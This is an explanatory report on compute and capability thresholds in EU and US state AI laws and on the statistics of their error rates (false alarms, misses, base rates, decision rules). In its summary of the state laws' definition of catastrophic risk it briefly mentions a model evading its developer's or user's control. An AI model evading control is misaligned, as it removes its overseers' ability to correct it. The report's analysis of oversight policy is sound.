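# Compute and Capability Thresholds in AI Regulation: What Their Error Rates Mean

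## Thresholds in AI law and the two ways they can be wrong

Several laws on artificial intelligence use a number to identify the most powerful models, whose developers then have extra duties to test, report on or guard them. The condition that sets off these duties is called a trigger, and the number in it is a threshold, or cutoff. A threshold can apply to training compute, which is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It can also apply to the score on a capability evaluation, which tests what a model can do in a domain such as cyberattack, biology or AI research.

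Legislators fear, for example, a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon. They use compute or a test score as a proxy for that danger because it is easier to observe. The proxy is imperfect, so some models above the threshold are harmless and some below it may be dangerous.

### The compute lines

The European Union's AI Act sets the lower of the two compute thresholds now in law. It classes some general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of distinct tasks, as models "with systemic risk". According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to that class if it has "high impact capabilities", evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The article specifies no benchmark or score, but a model is presumed to have high impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute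 is "greater than 10^25" floating-point operations. A provider may try to rebut this presumption.

The Commission can also place a model in the class without relying on the presumption, by designating it either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the list of factors the Commission must weigh, which begins with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the amount of compute.

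Classification brings four duties, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* gives in full. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure against intrusion. These duties have applied since August 2, 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, and *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the evaluation unit had 36 staff. The threshold may change, because Article 51 obliges the Commission to amend it when technical progress makes that necessary, and the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes it as "currently under review".

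The American state laws set their threshold ten times higher. California's SB 53, whose enacted text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data and general uses) trained with "greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. A frontier developer is anyone who has used, or "intends to use", that much compute to train a model.

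SB 53 also has a revenue test, which is unrelated to the model and determines which developers have heavier duties. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had annual gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish a short transparency report with each new model, covering matters such as the model's release date and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents and refrain from materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must also write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework", their own protocol for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments and the results in the transparency report, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of the models.

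New York eventually adopted the same definition. Its RAISE Act originally had a second test beside the 10^26 line, a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repeals the earlier article and replaces it with California's terms almost word for word. The thresholds are more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations and, for large developers, revenues above $500 million. The bill exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they are doing academic research. Illinois became the third state with such a law in July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway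 and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, uses the same two numbers. The three states therefore agree on which developers to cover and differ mainly in what happens once a developer is covered.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in October 2026 | In force | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from January 1, 2028 |
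| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Disclosure statement that a large developer must file in order to operate | None | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Yearly independent audit of large developers | No | No | Yes |

Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that "only a handful" of models currently exceed the higher threshold and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As training runs grow, a fixed threshold will therefore cover a very different set of models in four years.

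### Capability thresholds

A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it begins, so SB 53 can cover someone who only intends to train a frontier model. A capability test requires an existing model, but its results are more directly relevant to the risk. For example, a test of whether a model can plan a cyberattack is better evidence of cyberattack risk than the number of operations used to train the model.

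The larger difference is that the developer, not the legislature, chooses the number. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework must describe its approach to "defining and assessing thresholds" for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and the thresholds may have several tiers. New York and Illinois use the same clause. None of the three legislatures chose the tests or the pass marks, but they did define the harm that the thresholds are meant to guard against. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human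 oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

This gives a company's own cutoff some legal force. The developer must comply with its published framework, and in New York and Illinois failing to do so can cost up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. But the developer may rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The cutoff therefore binds the company only until the company changes it, which makes it weaker than a statutory threshold.

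### Two errors and how to count them

Whether a trigger has erred depends on its target condition, the property it exists to detect. The statutes set precise numerical thresholds but are less clear about this property. In its findings, the California legislature spoke of tracking "the frontier of artificial intelligence research" while sparing smaller companies behind it. It also conceded that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future. Suppose one such model, trained with a tenth of the threshold compute, can give expert help with a nerve agent. The law was right to exempt it if the target condition is being at the frontier, but made the most serious kind of mistake if the target condition is the ability to help with a weapon. This report uses the second reading from here on, because the harm is what justifies the duties.

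A trigger can be wrong in two ways. It can catch a model that doesn't have the target condition (a false alarm) or fail to catch one that does (a miss). The table shows an invented example in which a compute trigger catches 26 of 100 models.

| | Has the target condition | Lacks the target condition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger catches the model | 8 | 18 | 26 |
| Trigger lets the model through | 2 | 72 | 74 |
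| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of all models that have the target condition, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The miss rate is the share of dangerous models that the trigger lets through, here 2 of 10, or 20%. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless models that the trigger catches, here 18 of 90, also 20%. The false alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of caught models that are harmless, which is 18 of 26, or 69%.

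Raising the cutoff can exclude models that were caught before but cannot catch new ones, so false alarms can only fall or stay level, and misses can only rise or stay level. If the higher cutoff catches 5 of the dangerous models and 9 of the harmless ones, the false alarm rate halves to 10% and the miss rate rises from 20% to 50%. Lowering the cutoff has the opposite effect. A cutoff low enough to catch all 10 dangerous models might also catch 54 harmless ones, for a miss rate of zero and a false alarm rate of 60%. This trade-off exists because some harmless models used more compute than some dangerous ones. If the two groups did not overlap, a well-placed cutoff would make no errors. When they do overlap, reducing both error rates together requires a measure that separates the groups better than compute does.

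Extra conditions also shift the balance between the two errors, and the direction depends on whether the law joins them to the first with "and" or "or". California's heavier duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute test and a revenue test. If two of the eight dangerous models above the compute threshold come from companies with revenues under $500 million, those duties reach only six of the ten dangerous models, a miss rate of 40%. They also fall on fewer developers of harmless models. The Commission's power of designation works as an "or". The Commission can designate a dangerous model below 10^25 FLOP, which reduces misses, but it may also designate harmless models by mistake.

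All of these rates also depend on the reference class, the set of models being counted. If we add 900 harmless small models, all far below the cutoff, to the invented 100, the trigger treats each of the original models as before. Yet the false alarm rate drops from 20% to 18 in 990, or just under 2%, and the base rate drops from 10% to 1%. Counting enough models that nobody was worried about can therefore make a compute threshold look precise. The legal definitions suggest different reference classes. The Commission's guidelines treat a model as general-purpose if it used more than 10^23 FLOP in training and can generate language, which excludes most small models, whereas the American definition of a foundation model has no lower limit on compute.

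The left-hand column of the invented table shows which models have the target condition. Regulators don't start with this information about real models, so somebody has to find it out, usually with another imperfect test.

### Filters and final decisions

How much each error matters depends on what the trigger sets off. Some triggers are filters that only start further scrutiny. Others restrict a model by stopping its release, limiting its use or taking it off the market, and the restriction stands unless someone reverses it.

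The compute thresholds are mostly filters. In Europe, a provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must evaluate the model and report on it. In California, a developer whose model passes 10^26 FLOP must publish information and report incidents. Neither threshold keeps a model off the market. New York and Illinois are slightly closer to restricting models, because a large developer may not operate a frontier model there without a disclosure statement on file. However, the statement identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, and its contents don't depend on what the model can do. False alarms still cost money under a filter, because developers must pay for Europe's cybersecurity duty and Illinois's yearly audit whether or not the model is dangerous.

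Other rules govern the final decisions about releasing a model or keeping it on the market. The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model" where this is "necessary and appropriate". The article contains no FLOP count, but an evaluation must have given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" before the Commission asks for measures to mitigate a risk. Under the state laws, companies' frameworks must explain how a developer reviews its risk assessments when it decides whether to deploy a model, and a capability threshold in a framework can hold back a release.

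A later evaluation can correct a filter's false alarms, but not its misses. Suppose that the 26 models caught in the table go on to a thorough evaluation, and that the evaluators restrict 7 of the 8 dangerous ones and, wrongly, 3 of the 18 harmless ones. The evaluation clears 15 of the filter's 18 false alarms, though all 26 models have to be tested. The filter's two misses remain, because those models were never sent for testing, and the evaluation adds one more. Over both stages, the false alarm rate is 3 in 90 and the miss rate is 3 in 10. Many false alarms are therefore acceptable in a filter if they allow it to miss few dangerous models, as long as the next stage is good and not too expensive. A final decision has no later stage to correct it, so its false alarms deprive people of a useful model and its misses put a dangerous one in their hands.

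None of the provisions above states how many errors of either kind the legislature was prepared to accept. When California's Department of Technology makes its yearly recommendations on the definitions in SB 53, the first due by January 1, 2027, it must consider how simple they are to apply, whether outsiders can verify them, and whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered. These required considerations do not include how many dangerous models fall below the threshold. The first question is whether rules of this kind should have error rates chosen in advance and checked against the record. The second, which arises even if they should, is what a regulator can infer about one of the 26 caught models if she knows that the trigger catches 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones.

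## Setting a cutoff from the costs of its errors

To choose error rates in advance, a legislature has to decide how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one miss. In the invented example of 100 models, the middle cutoff produced 18 false alarms and 2 misses, the higher one 9 and 5, and the lower one 54 and none. If a miss is no worse than a false alarm, the higher cutoff is best because it produces the fewest errors, 14. If a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms, the lower cutoff is best because its errors are equivalent to 54 false alarms, compared with 118 for the middle cutoff and 259 for the higher one. The middle cutoff is best only if a miss is between 3 and 18 times as bad as a false alarm. A legislature that chose it would be implicitly making that judgment, even if nobody had discussed it.

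Statisticians have developed several methods for choosing a cutoff. They differ mainly in how much the person choosing has to know about base rates and the costs of errors.

### Fixing the false alarm rate

Neyman and Pearson (1933), in *On the Problem of the most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, looked for "rules to govern our behaviour" that would not be wrong too often in the long run. They did not expect such a rule to settle whether a hypothesis is true in a particular case. This is a problem for a regulator who has to deal with one model. For an AI trigger, the hypothesis is that a model is harmless. A false alarm means rejecting that hypothesis when it is true, and a miss means accepting it when it is false.

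Their method sets a ceiling on the false alarm rate and then picks, from the rules that stay within it, the one with the fewest misses. They proved that this rule flags every model whose likelihood ratio is above a constant determined by the ceiling. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a model's result is if the model is dangerous than if it is harmless.

Catching the models in any range of scores adds some false alarms and prevents some misses. The likelihood ratio measures how much the detection rate rises for each unit of increase in the false alarm rate. The rule that misses the fewest models under a ceiling on the false alarm rate starts with the scores that have the highest ratio and works down until it reaches the ceiling. Any other rule with the same false alarm rate replaces some of those scores with lower-ratio ones, so it misses more.

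Suppose that scores on a capability test are normally distributed within each group, with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0 for harmless models and 2 for dangerous ones. Higher scores always have higher likelihood ratios here, so the best rule is a single cutoff. For a false alarm rate of 5%, the cutoff is 1.645, because 5% of harmless models score above that. The cutoff misses the 36% of dangerous models that score at least 0.355 below their group's average.

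To find this cutoff, a regulator only needs to know how harmless models score. If dangerous models averaged 1 or 3 instead of 2, 1.645 would still be the best cutoff with a 5% false alarm rate, but it would miss 74% of them if they averaged 1 and 9% if they averaged 3. This helps when there are many harmless models to test and few dangerous ones, but the regulator can't work out the miss rate without knowing how dangerous models score.

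The quality of the measure also matters. In one example, Neyman and Pearson compared two measures for detecting, from five observations, that a quantity varied twice as much as supposed. With both set to a false alarm rate of 1%, the better measure missed the change 42% of the time and the other missed it 49% of the time.

The method's weakness is that it provides no basis for choosing the 5%. Neyman and Pearson compared the problem to deciding how many judges' votes should convict a prisoner, which depends on the punishment and on the danger from released criminals. They wrote that mathematics could control the risks, but that the balance "must be left to the investigator". The mathematics also allows a regulator to cap the miss rate at 5% instead of the false alarm rate, which would put the cutoff at 0.355 and produce false alarms for 36% of harmless models.

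People set many real thresholds in the opposite order, fixing the number first and accepting whatever error rates follow. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*, describe this in manufacturing, where buyers often approve a production process if an index of its consistency reaches 1.33. Inspectors typically estimate the index from 20 to 50 parts, and the cutoff stays the same however many they measure. The error rates therefore depend on how much the estimates vary, and nobody has chosen them. The compute thresholds in the AI laws are similar, and they also come without stated error rates.

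### Minimising expected cost

In *Statistical Decision Functions*, the statistician Abraham Wald (1950) assigned a loss to every combination of a decision and a true state of the world. He defined the risk of a procedure as its expected loss plus the expected cost of testing. The user had to supply the losses, which Wald called a "datum of the problem", and he admitted that they could be hard to quantify. If the user also has a prior probability for each state, the natural choice is the procedure with the lowest average risk. *An Essentially Complete Class of Admissible Decision Functions* (Wald, 1947) calls this procedure the Bayes solution.

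For a trigger, the prior probability is the base rate, p. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Each is how much more the wrong decision costs than the right one, so M includes only harm that regulation would have prevented.

Consider all the models with a particular score. The number of dangerous ones is proportional to p times the probability of that score for a dangerous model. The number of harmless ones is proportional to (1 − p) times the probability of that score for a harmless model. Regulating the whole group costs F for each harmless model in it, and leaving the group alone costs M for each dangerous one. Regulation is therefore the cheaper choice, or at least no dearer, when

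M × p × (probability of the score if dangerous) ≥ F × (1 − p) × (probability of the score if harmless).

Dividing both sides by M × p and by the probability of the score if harmless gives the rule:

**regulate when the likelihood ratio ≥ (F/M) × (1 − p)/p.**

Like Neyman and Pearson's rule, this rule flags the models whose likelihood ratio is high enough. But here the constant that the ratio is compared with comes from the costs of the errors and the base rate, and the false alarm rate follows from it.

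The same rule can be written in terms of the probability that a model is dangerous, given its score: the regulator should act when that probability is at least F/(F + M). *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) states the rule in this form for factory processes, where a process should be approved if its probability of failing the requirement is no more than the cost of a false rejection divided by the sum of the two error costs.

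Suppose that 10% of models are dangerous and that a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm. Both numbers are invented, but the cost ratio is easier to judge in dollars. If complying with the rules costs the developer of a harmless model $2 million, a miss costs $100 million on average. A miss would cost that much if it carried a 10% chance of a $1 billion disaster that regulation would have averted, and $1 billion is the level of property damage in the state laws.

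The required likelihood ratio is (1/50) × (0.9/0.1), or 0.18. For the two normal distributions above, the likelihood ratio at a score of x is e^(2x − 2). Setting this equal to 0.18 gives 2x − 2 = −1.715, so the cutoff is about 0.14.

The next table gives the expected cost per model, counting each false alarm as 1 and each miss as 50. This cost is the share of models that are harmless times the false alarm rate, plus 50 times the share that are dangerous times the miss rate.

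| Policy | False alarm rate | Miss rate | Cost of false alarms | Cost of misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 1.645 | 5% | 36% | 0.05 | 1.81 | 1.85 |
| Cutoff at 0.14 | 44% | 3% | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Regulate every model | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Regulate no model | 0% | 100% | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The 5% rule costs more than three times as much as the best cutoff and twice as much as regulating every model without running the test. Compared with the best cutoff, it reduces the cost of false alarms by 0.35 but raises the cost of misses by 1.65.

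The best cutoff, 0.14, is barely above the average score of a harmless model. A model with exactly that score has about a 2% probability of being dangerous, and the score is more typical of harmless models than dangerous ones. The model is still worth regulating because missing a dangerous model does so much harm. Regulating a model under this rule therefore does not mean that regulators have found it to be dangerous.

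We can also work backwards from a cutoff to the assumptions that would make it the best choice. With a 10% base rate, 1.645 is the best cutoff only if a miss is about 2.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 50 times as bad, 1.645 is best only if about 1 model in 180 is dangerous. A cutoff chosen without discussing how bad each error is still implies such assumptions. Wald showed that, under weak conditions, any procedure that is not a Bayes solution for some set of prior probabilities can be replaced by one that is, and that does at least as well whatever the truth is.

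This calculation treats every miss as equally harmful, although some dangerous models would be much worse than others. Wald allowed for such differences in an example about inspecting goods, where the loss from accepting a bad batch grew with its share of defective items. If the most dangerous AI models tend to get the highest scores, dangerous models just below the cutoff are less harmful than the average dangerous model, and basing M on the average makes the cutoff too low.

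### How far the answer moves

Neither the base rate nor the cost ratio is known precisely for AI models, so it matters how much the cutoff depends on them. The table gives the best cutoff for nine combinations of the two, with its false alarm rate and miss rate. The score distributions are the same in all nine.

| Base rate | A miss costs 5 false alarms | A miss costs 50 | A miss costs 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
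| 1% | 2.49 (0.6%, 69%) | 1.34 (9%, 26%) | 0.19 (42%, 4%) |
| 10% | 1.29 (10%, 24%) | 0.14 (44%, 3%) | −1.01 (84%, 0.1%) |
| 30% | 0.62 (27%, 8%) | −0.53 (70%, 0.6%) | −1.68 (95%, 0.01%) |

The test is the same in every cell, but the false alarm rate of the best rule ranges from under 1% to 95%. Two people who agree about what the test measures could therefore disagree about whether to regulate almost nobody or almost everybody.

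Each tenfold increase in the cost of a miss lowers the cutoff by 1.15. A tenfold increase in the base rate has nearly the same effect when the base rate is low. The two inputs can therefore offset each other. A 1% base rate with a cost ratio of 500 gives almost the same cutoff as a 10% base rate with a ratio of 50, so people who disagree about both inputs may still support the same rule.

When a miss is bad enough compared with a false alarm, using the test is only slightly better than regulating every model. With a 10% base rate and a cost ratio of 500, the best cutoff has an expected cost of 0.82, against 0.90 for regulating them all. This 8% saving could disappear if the test were expensive to run.

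Underestimating the base rate can do more harm than overestimating it. Suppose that a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms. If the regulator assumes a base rate of 10% when it is really 1%, she sets the cutoff at 0.14 and the average loss per model is equivalent to 0.45 false alarms, compared with 0.22 at the best cutoff. If she assumes 1% when it is really 10%, the average loss is 1.36, compared with 0.56 at the best cutoff. The excess is 0.24 in the first case and 0.80 in the second, so a regulator who thinks the two base rates equally likely should lean towards the lower cutoff, the one for a base rate of 10%.

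### Choosing without a base rate

Regulators may feel unable to estimate a base rate, particularly for a capability that no model has yet shown. Wald proposed the minimax rule for cases like this. It picks the procedure whose highest expected loss across the possible states is smallest.

In the example, the expected cost is the false alarm rate if a model is harmless and 50 times the miss rate if it is dangerous. Lowering the cutoff raises the first cost and reduces the second, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. That happens at a cutoff of −0.26, with 60% false alarms and 1.2% misses. The expected cost is then 0.60 per model at any base rate. This is close to the minimum of 0.56 if 10% of models are dangerous, but nearly three times the minimum if only 1% are.

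In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued that minimax was too pessimistic for general use, calling it "the counsel of extreme conservatism or pessimism". He drew on Wald's proofs that, under mild conditions, a minimax rule is the Bayes solution for the least favourable prior probabilities, the ones a hostile opponent would choose. In the example, the regulator acts as if 20% of models were dangerous. If she decides that a miss is as bad as 500 false alarms instead of 50, the implied share falls to 9%, even though the actual share doesn't depend on how much anyone dislikes misses. Jeffrey objected that minimax treats nature as if it responded to human preferences in this way.

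Wald had anticipated the objection. In a passage that Jeffrey quotes, he granted that nature does not want to maximise our losses, but thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did when its choice is unknown. Jeffrey accepted that extreme caution is sometimes right, but said that an account of when it is right was missing.

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested a less pessimistic version, minimax regret, which the economist Charles Manski has since applied to medical treatment and public policy. Regret is a rule's cost minus the cost of the rule that would have been best had the truth been known. The regulator chooses the rule whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the example, if the regulator knows nothing about the base rate, the cutoff is again −0.26, because the right decision about each model has no cost and regret therefore equals cost.

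Minimax and minimax regret give different cutoffs if she can give a range for the base rate. Suppose she is confident only that it is between 1% and 10%. Minimax uses 10%, the case with the highest expected loss, and sets the cutoff at 0.14. If the base rate is actually 1%, her regret is 0.24. Minimax regret sets the cutoff at about 0.60, with 27% false alarms and 8% misses. Her regret is just under 0.10 at either end of the range and smaller in between. Minimax regret seems the better choice for a regulator who can defend a range but not a single figure. She still needs the cost ratio, as she would under either of the other rules that use losses.

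### Who decides what a miss costs

Test results can show how often a rule errs but not how bad each error is. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what this means for scientists. Their debate is about inductive risk, the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

*The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that no evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so scientists must decide when the evidence is strong enough to accept or reject it. That decision depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want much better evidence that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that scientists make ethical judgements as part of their work, at least when they choose a significance level, and that they would do better to make them consciously.

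Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis would require such a judgement, but denied that scientists should accept hypotheses at all. His example was a batch of polio vaccine that might contain live virus. The evidence might be good enough to justify injecting a pet monkey but not a child, so a scientist who declares the vaccine safe or unsafe will mislead either the vet or the doctor. If she reports a probability instead, each of them can weigh the consequences for their own patient.

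AI evaluations raise the same difficulty, because one test can inform several decisions. Suppose that withholding a harmless model from the market costs ten times as much as testing it further, and that a miss costs the same in both cases. If the ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false alarm is 50 for further testing, it is 5 for withholding. With a 10% base rate, the cutoff is 0.14 for further testing and 1.29 for withholding, so a model that scores 0.8 should get more tests but stay on sale. Regulators could make both decisions from a published score with the error rates at each cutoff, but not from a single verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous".

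Rudner had considered this way out and rejected it. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 2% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 2%, which again requires a value judgement. Jeffrey replied that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities, but he admitted that Rudner's point was one of the most serious difficulties for his own view and might be fatal to it. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, accepts that critics had found real faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for science advisers, who she thinks have to make value judgements for pragmatic reasons.

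*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) raises a more practical objection to Jeffrey, based on how scientists produce the numbers they report. It examines research on whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Too many false positives in such studies lead to overregulation, which costs industry money, and too many false negatives lead to underregulation, which harms public health. A larger study would reduce both kinds of error, but a two-year study of only 200 rats cost about $3 million.

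Her most telling evidence concerns a 1978 study of dioxin by toxicologists at the chemical company Dow. Pathologists examined the study's rat liver slides three times and counted a different number of tumours each time. In the last review, in 1990, seven experts could not agree on how to classify some slides and decided by majority vote. The new reading made dioxin look less dangerous, and Maine relaxed its regulation. Hiding the doses from the pathologists could not have made them fully neutral, because the livers of the most heavily dosed rats showed visible signs of poisoning. They had to classify borderline slides knowing which way each choice would push the result.

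Douglas concludes that leaving the value judgements to policymakers does not work, because some are made long before the results reach a policymaker. A tester in an AI evaluation can make such a judgement when deciding whether a partly correct answer to a question about weapons counts as a success. Suppose strict marking lowers the scores of dangerous models by half a point and leaves those of harmless models unchanged. At a cutoff of 0.14, the miss rate then rises from 3% to 9%, and a legislature that looked only at the cutoff would not notice.

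Jeffrey's division of labour still seems right for setting the cost ratio. Testers have no special knowledge of how many needless evaluations are worth one avoided disaster, and a legislature is accountable for its choice in a way that they aren't. But to choose properly, the legislature also needs to know how the testers marked borderline answers and how much different marking would change the error rates.

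## What an error rate says about a single model

Suppose the legislature has settled on a false alarm rate of 5%, and a developer's model scores above the cutoff of 1.645. The chance that the model is harmless is the share of caught models that are harmless, which may be far larger than 5%. A developer who puts that chance at 5% is confusing it with the false alarm rate, which is the share of harmless models that are caught.

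### The chance that a caught model is dangerous

If 10% of models are dangerous, a batch of 1,000 contains 100 dangerous models and 900 harmless ones. About 64 of the dangerous models and 45 of the harmless ones score above 1.645, so the trigger catches 109 models. Of these, 59% are dangerous and 41% are false alarms. The 59% is the trigger's predictive value, the probability that a model it catches is dangerous.

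The likelihood ratio gives the same answer more directly. It is 12.8 here, because dangerous models cross the cutoff 63.9% of the time and harmless ones 5% of the time. Before the test, the odds that a model is dangerous are 1 to 9. Multiplying them by 12.8 gives odds of 12.8 to 9, or a probability of 59%. For the invented compute trigger that flags 80% of dangerous models and 20% of harmless ones, the ratio is 4, which gives odds of 4 to 9, or a probability of 31%.

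Both answers depend on the base rate. If 1% of models are dangerous, a likelihood ratio of 12.8 gives an 11% probability that a model is dangerous. The encyclopedia article *Statistics, Foundations of* gives a similar example from medicine, a test whose positive result has a likelihood ratio of 95 to 2. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has less than a 5% chance of having it. The article points out that even statisticians who reject Bayesian methods accept this calculation when the base rate comes from observed frequencies. They object when it comes from opinion, and an AI regulator may have no other source for it.

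Reporting only that a model "crossed" the threshold also omits most of the information in its test score. The next table compares "crossed" with some exact scores, using the likelihood ratio e^(2x − 2) for a score of x.

| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of danger, 1% base rate | 10% base rate | 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not crossed | 0.38 | 0.4% | 4% | 14% |
| Crossed | 12.8 | 11% | 59% | 85% |
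| Score of 1.65 | 3.7 | 4% | 29% | 61% |
| Score of 3 | 55 | 36% | 86% | 96% |

The 59% is the average chance of being dangerous across all models that cross the threshold, including some with very high scores. A model that barely crosses, at 1.65, is probably harmless, with a 29% chance of being dangerous. A model that scores 1.60 falls below the threshold and has a 27% chance, so the law treats the two models differently even though they are almost equally likely to be dangerous.

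Moving the cutoff changes the error rates and the meaning of "crossed", but not the evidence in a particular score. With the cutoff at 0.14, the false alarm rate is 44%, the miss rate is 3%, and "crossed" has a likelihood ratio of only 2.2, which raises the probability of danger from 10% to 20%. A model that scores 3 still has an 86% chance of being dangerous. The lower cutoff also catches a model that scores 0.5, even though that score is more typical of harmless models and reduces the probability of danger from 10% to 4%.

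### Rules of behaviour and claims about a case

Neyman used error rates to justify a rule for many cases, not a conclusion about any one of them, so none of this would have troubled him. In *Inductive Behavior as a Basic Concept of Philosophy of Science*, Neyman (1957) argued that "inductive reasoning" was a misnomer for what statisticians do with data. He preferred "inductive behavior", meaning the adjustment of our actions to what we observe. In *Frequentist probability and frequentist statistics*, Neyman (1977) similarly described the statistician as guessing at the chance mechanism behind a phenomenon and then deducing the rules of action that succeed most.

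Neyman's view suits legislation quite well. A law is a rule for many cases, and a legislature can defend a threshold by showing that it seldom errs, without claiming to know anything about the next model. But a developer whose model is caught can learn from this view only that the rule catches few harmless models, not whether hers is one of them.

In *Logic of Statistical Inference* (1965), the philosopher Ian Hacking thought that this confused betting before a trial with appraising a hypothesis after it. In the example, somebody who bets before the test that the trigger will classify a model correctly should expect to win 92% of the time, since it correctly classifies 64% of dangerous models and 95% of harmless ones. Once the score is known, the 92% no longer applies. If the model scored 1.65, the verdict "dangerous" is right with probability 29%, and if it scored −1, the verdict "harmless"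 is right with probability 99.8%.

Hacking proposed what he called the law of likelihood for appraising hypotheses after the trial. Under this law, a result supports one hypothesis over another if the result is more probable under the first. On many accounts, the likelihood ratio measures how strong that support is. The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who rejects the law as an account of evidence, calls it "intuitively plausible" in *Error Probing Tools versus Logics of Evidence* (2018).

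The statistician Allan Birnbaum tried to keep error rates while still drawing conclusions about the individual case. His 1977 paper, *The Neyman-Pearson Theory as Decision Theory, and as Inference Theory*, contrasts a lamp manufacturer with a geneticist. The manufacturer tests 25 lamps from a batch and sells the batch if fewer than 3 are defective. If good batches contain 4% defective lamps and bad ones 10%, this rule withholds 8% of the good batches and sells 54% of the bad ones. Those two numbers describe the rule completely for the manufacturer's purposes, because selling a batch is an action. The geneticist who "rejects" the hypothesis that two genes lie on different chromosomes is reporting that the evidence favours a link between them, which is not an action in this sense. Birnbaum summed up the contrast as one between deciding *to* do something and deciding *that* something is true.

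The compute laws differ in the same way. California regulates models above its threshold without inferring anything about what they can do. The AI Act presumes that a model above its threshold has high impact capabilities, and the provider may try to rebut that presumption. An argument that a particular model is less capable than its compute suggests could therefore succeed in Europe, but it is irrelevant in California.

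Birnbaum proposed reporting the verdict together with both error rates and reading the whole as evidence. He required that a method rarely find strong evidence for a hypothesis when its rival is true, and find it much more often when the hypothesis itself is true. He called this the confidence concept, and he gave examples of how he would judge particular rates. Applied to an AI trigger, he would call "crossed" strong evidence of danger if the false alarm rate were 6% and the miss rate 8%, and very strong evidence if they were 1% and 20%. If both rates were 50%, "crossed" would be as worthless as a coin toss. He would call "not crossed" only weak evidence of harmlessness if the trigger had no false alarms but missed 20% of dangerous models.

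Birnbaum's judgements fit the likelihood ratios well, though he did not convert them into ratios himself. The very strong result has a ratio of 80, the strong one 15, the weak one 5 and the worthless one 1. On this scale, a verdict of "crossed" at a cutoff of 1.645 is fairly strong evidence, because its ratio is 12.8. But a score of 1.65 has a ratio of 3.7, which is lower than that of the result he called weak. A report that contains only the verdict and its error rates therefore overstates the evidence against every model that barely crosses.

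In his reply to Birnbaum, *Decisions as statistical evidence and Birnbaum's 'confidence concept'* (1977), the statistician John Pratt calls reading tests as evidence "difficult and counterintuitive", if it is possible at all. Birnbaum had said that if scientists' conclusions are not really decisions, then arguments about good decisions don't support Bayesian methods. Pratt pointed out that in that case they don't support Neyman and Pearson's methods either. Similarly, a proof that a regulator's trigger has the fewest misses for its false alarm rate is a reason to adopt the trigger, but not a reason to believe anything about a model it catches.

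### The average of two tests

Birnbaum had come to this position through a theorem whose conclusion he later wanted to avoid. In 1962 he asked when two results have the same "evidential meaning", which is what a result supports about the case in hand. *Allan Birnbaum's Conception of Statistical Evidence* (Giere, 1977) explains that he laid down principles for when evidential meaning is the same in two experiments, without defining it directly.

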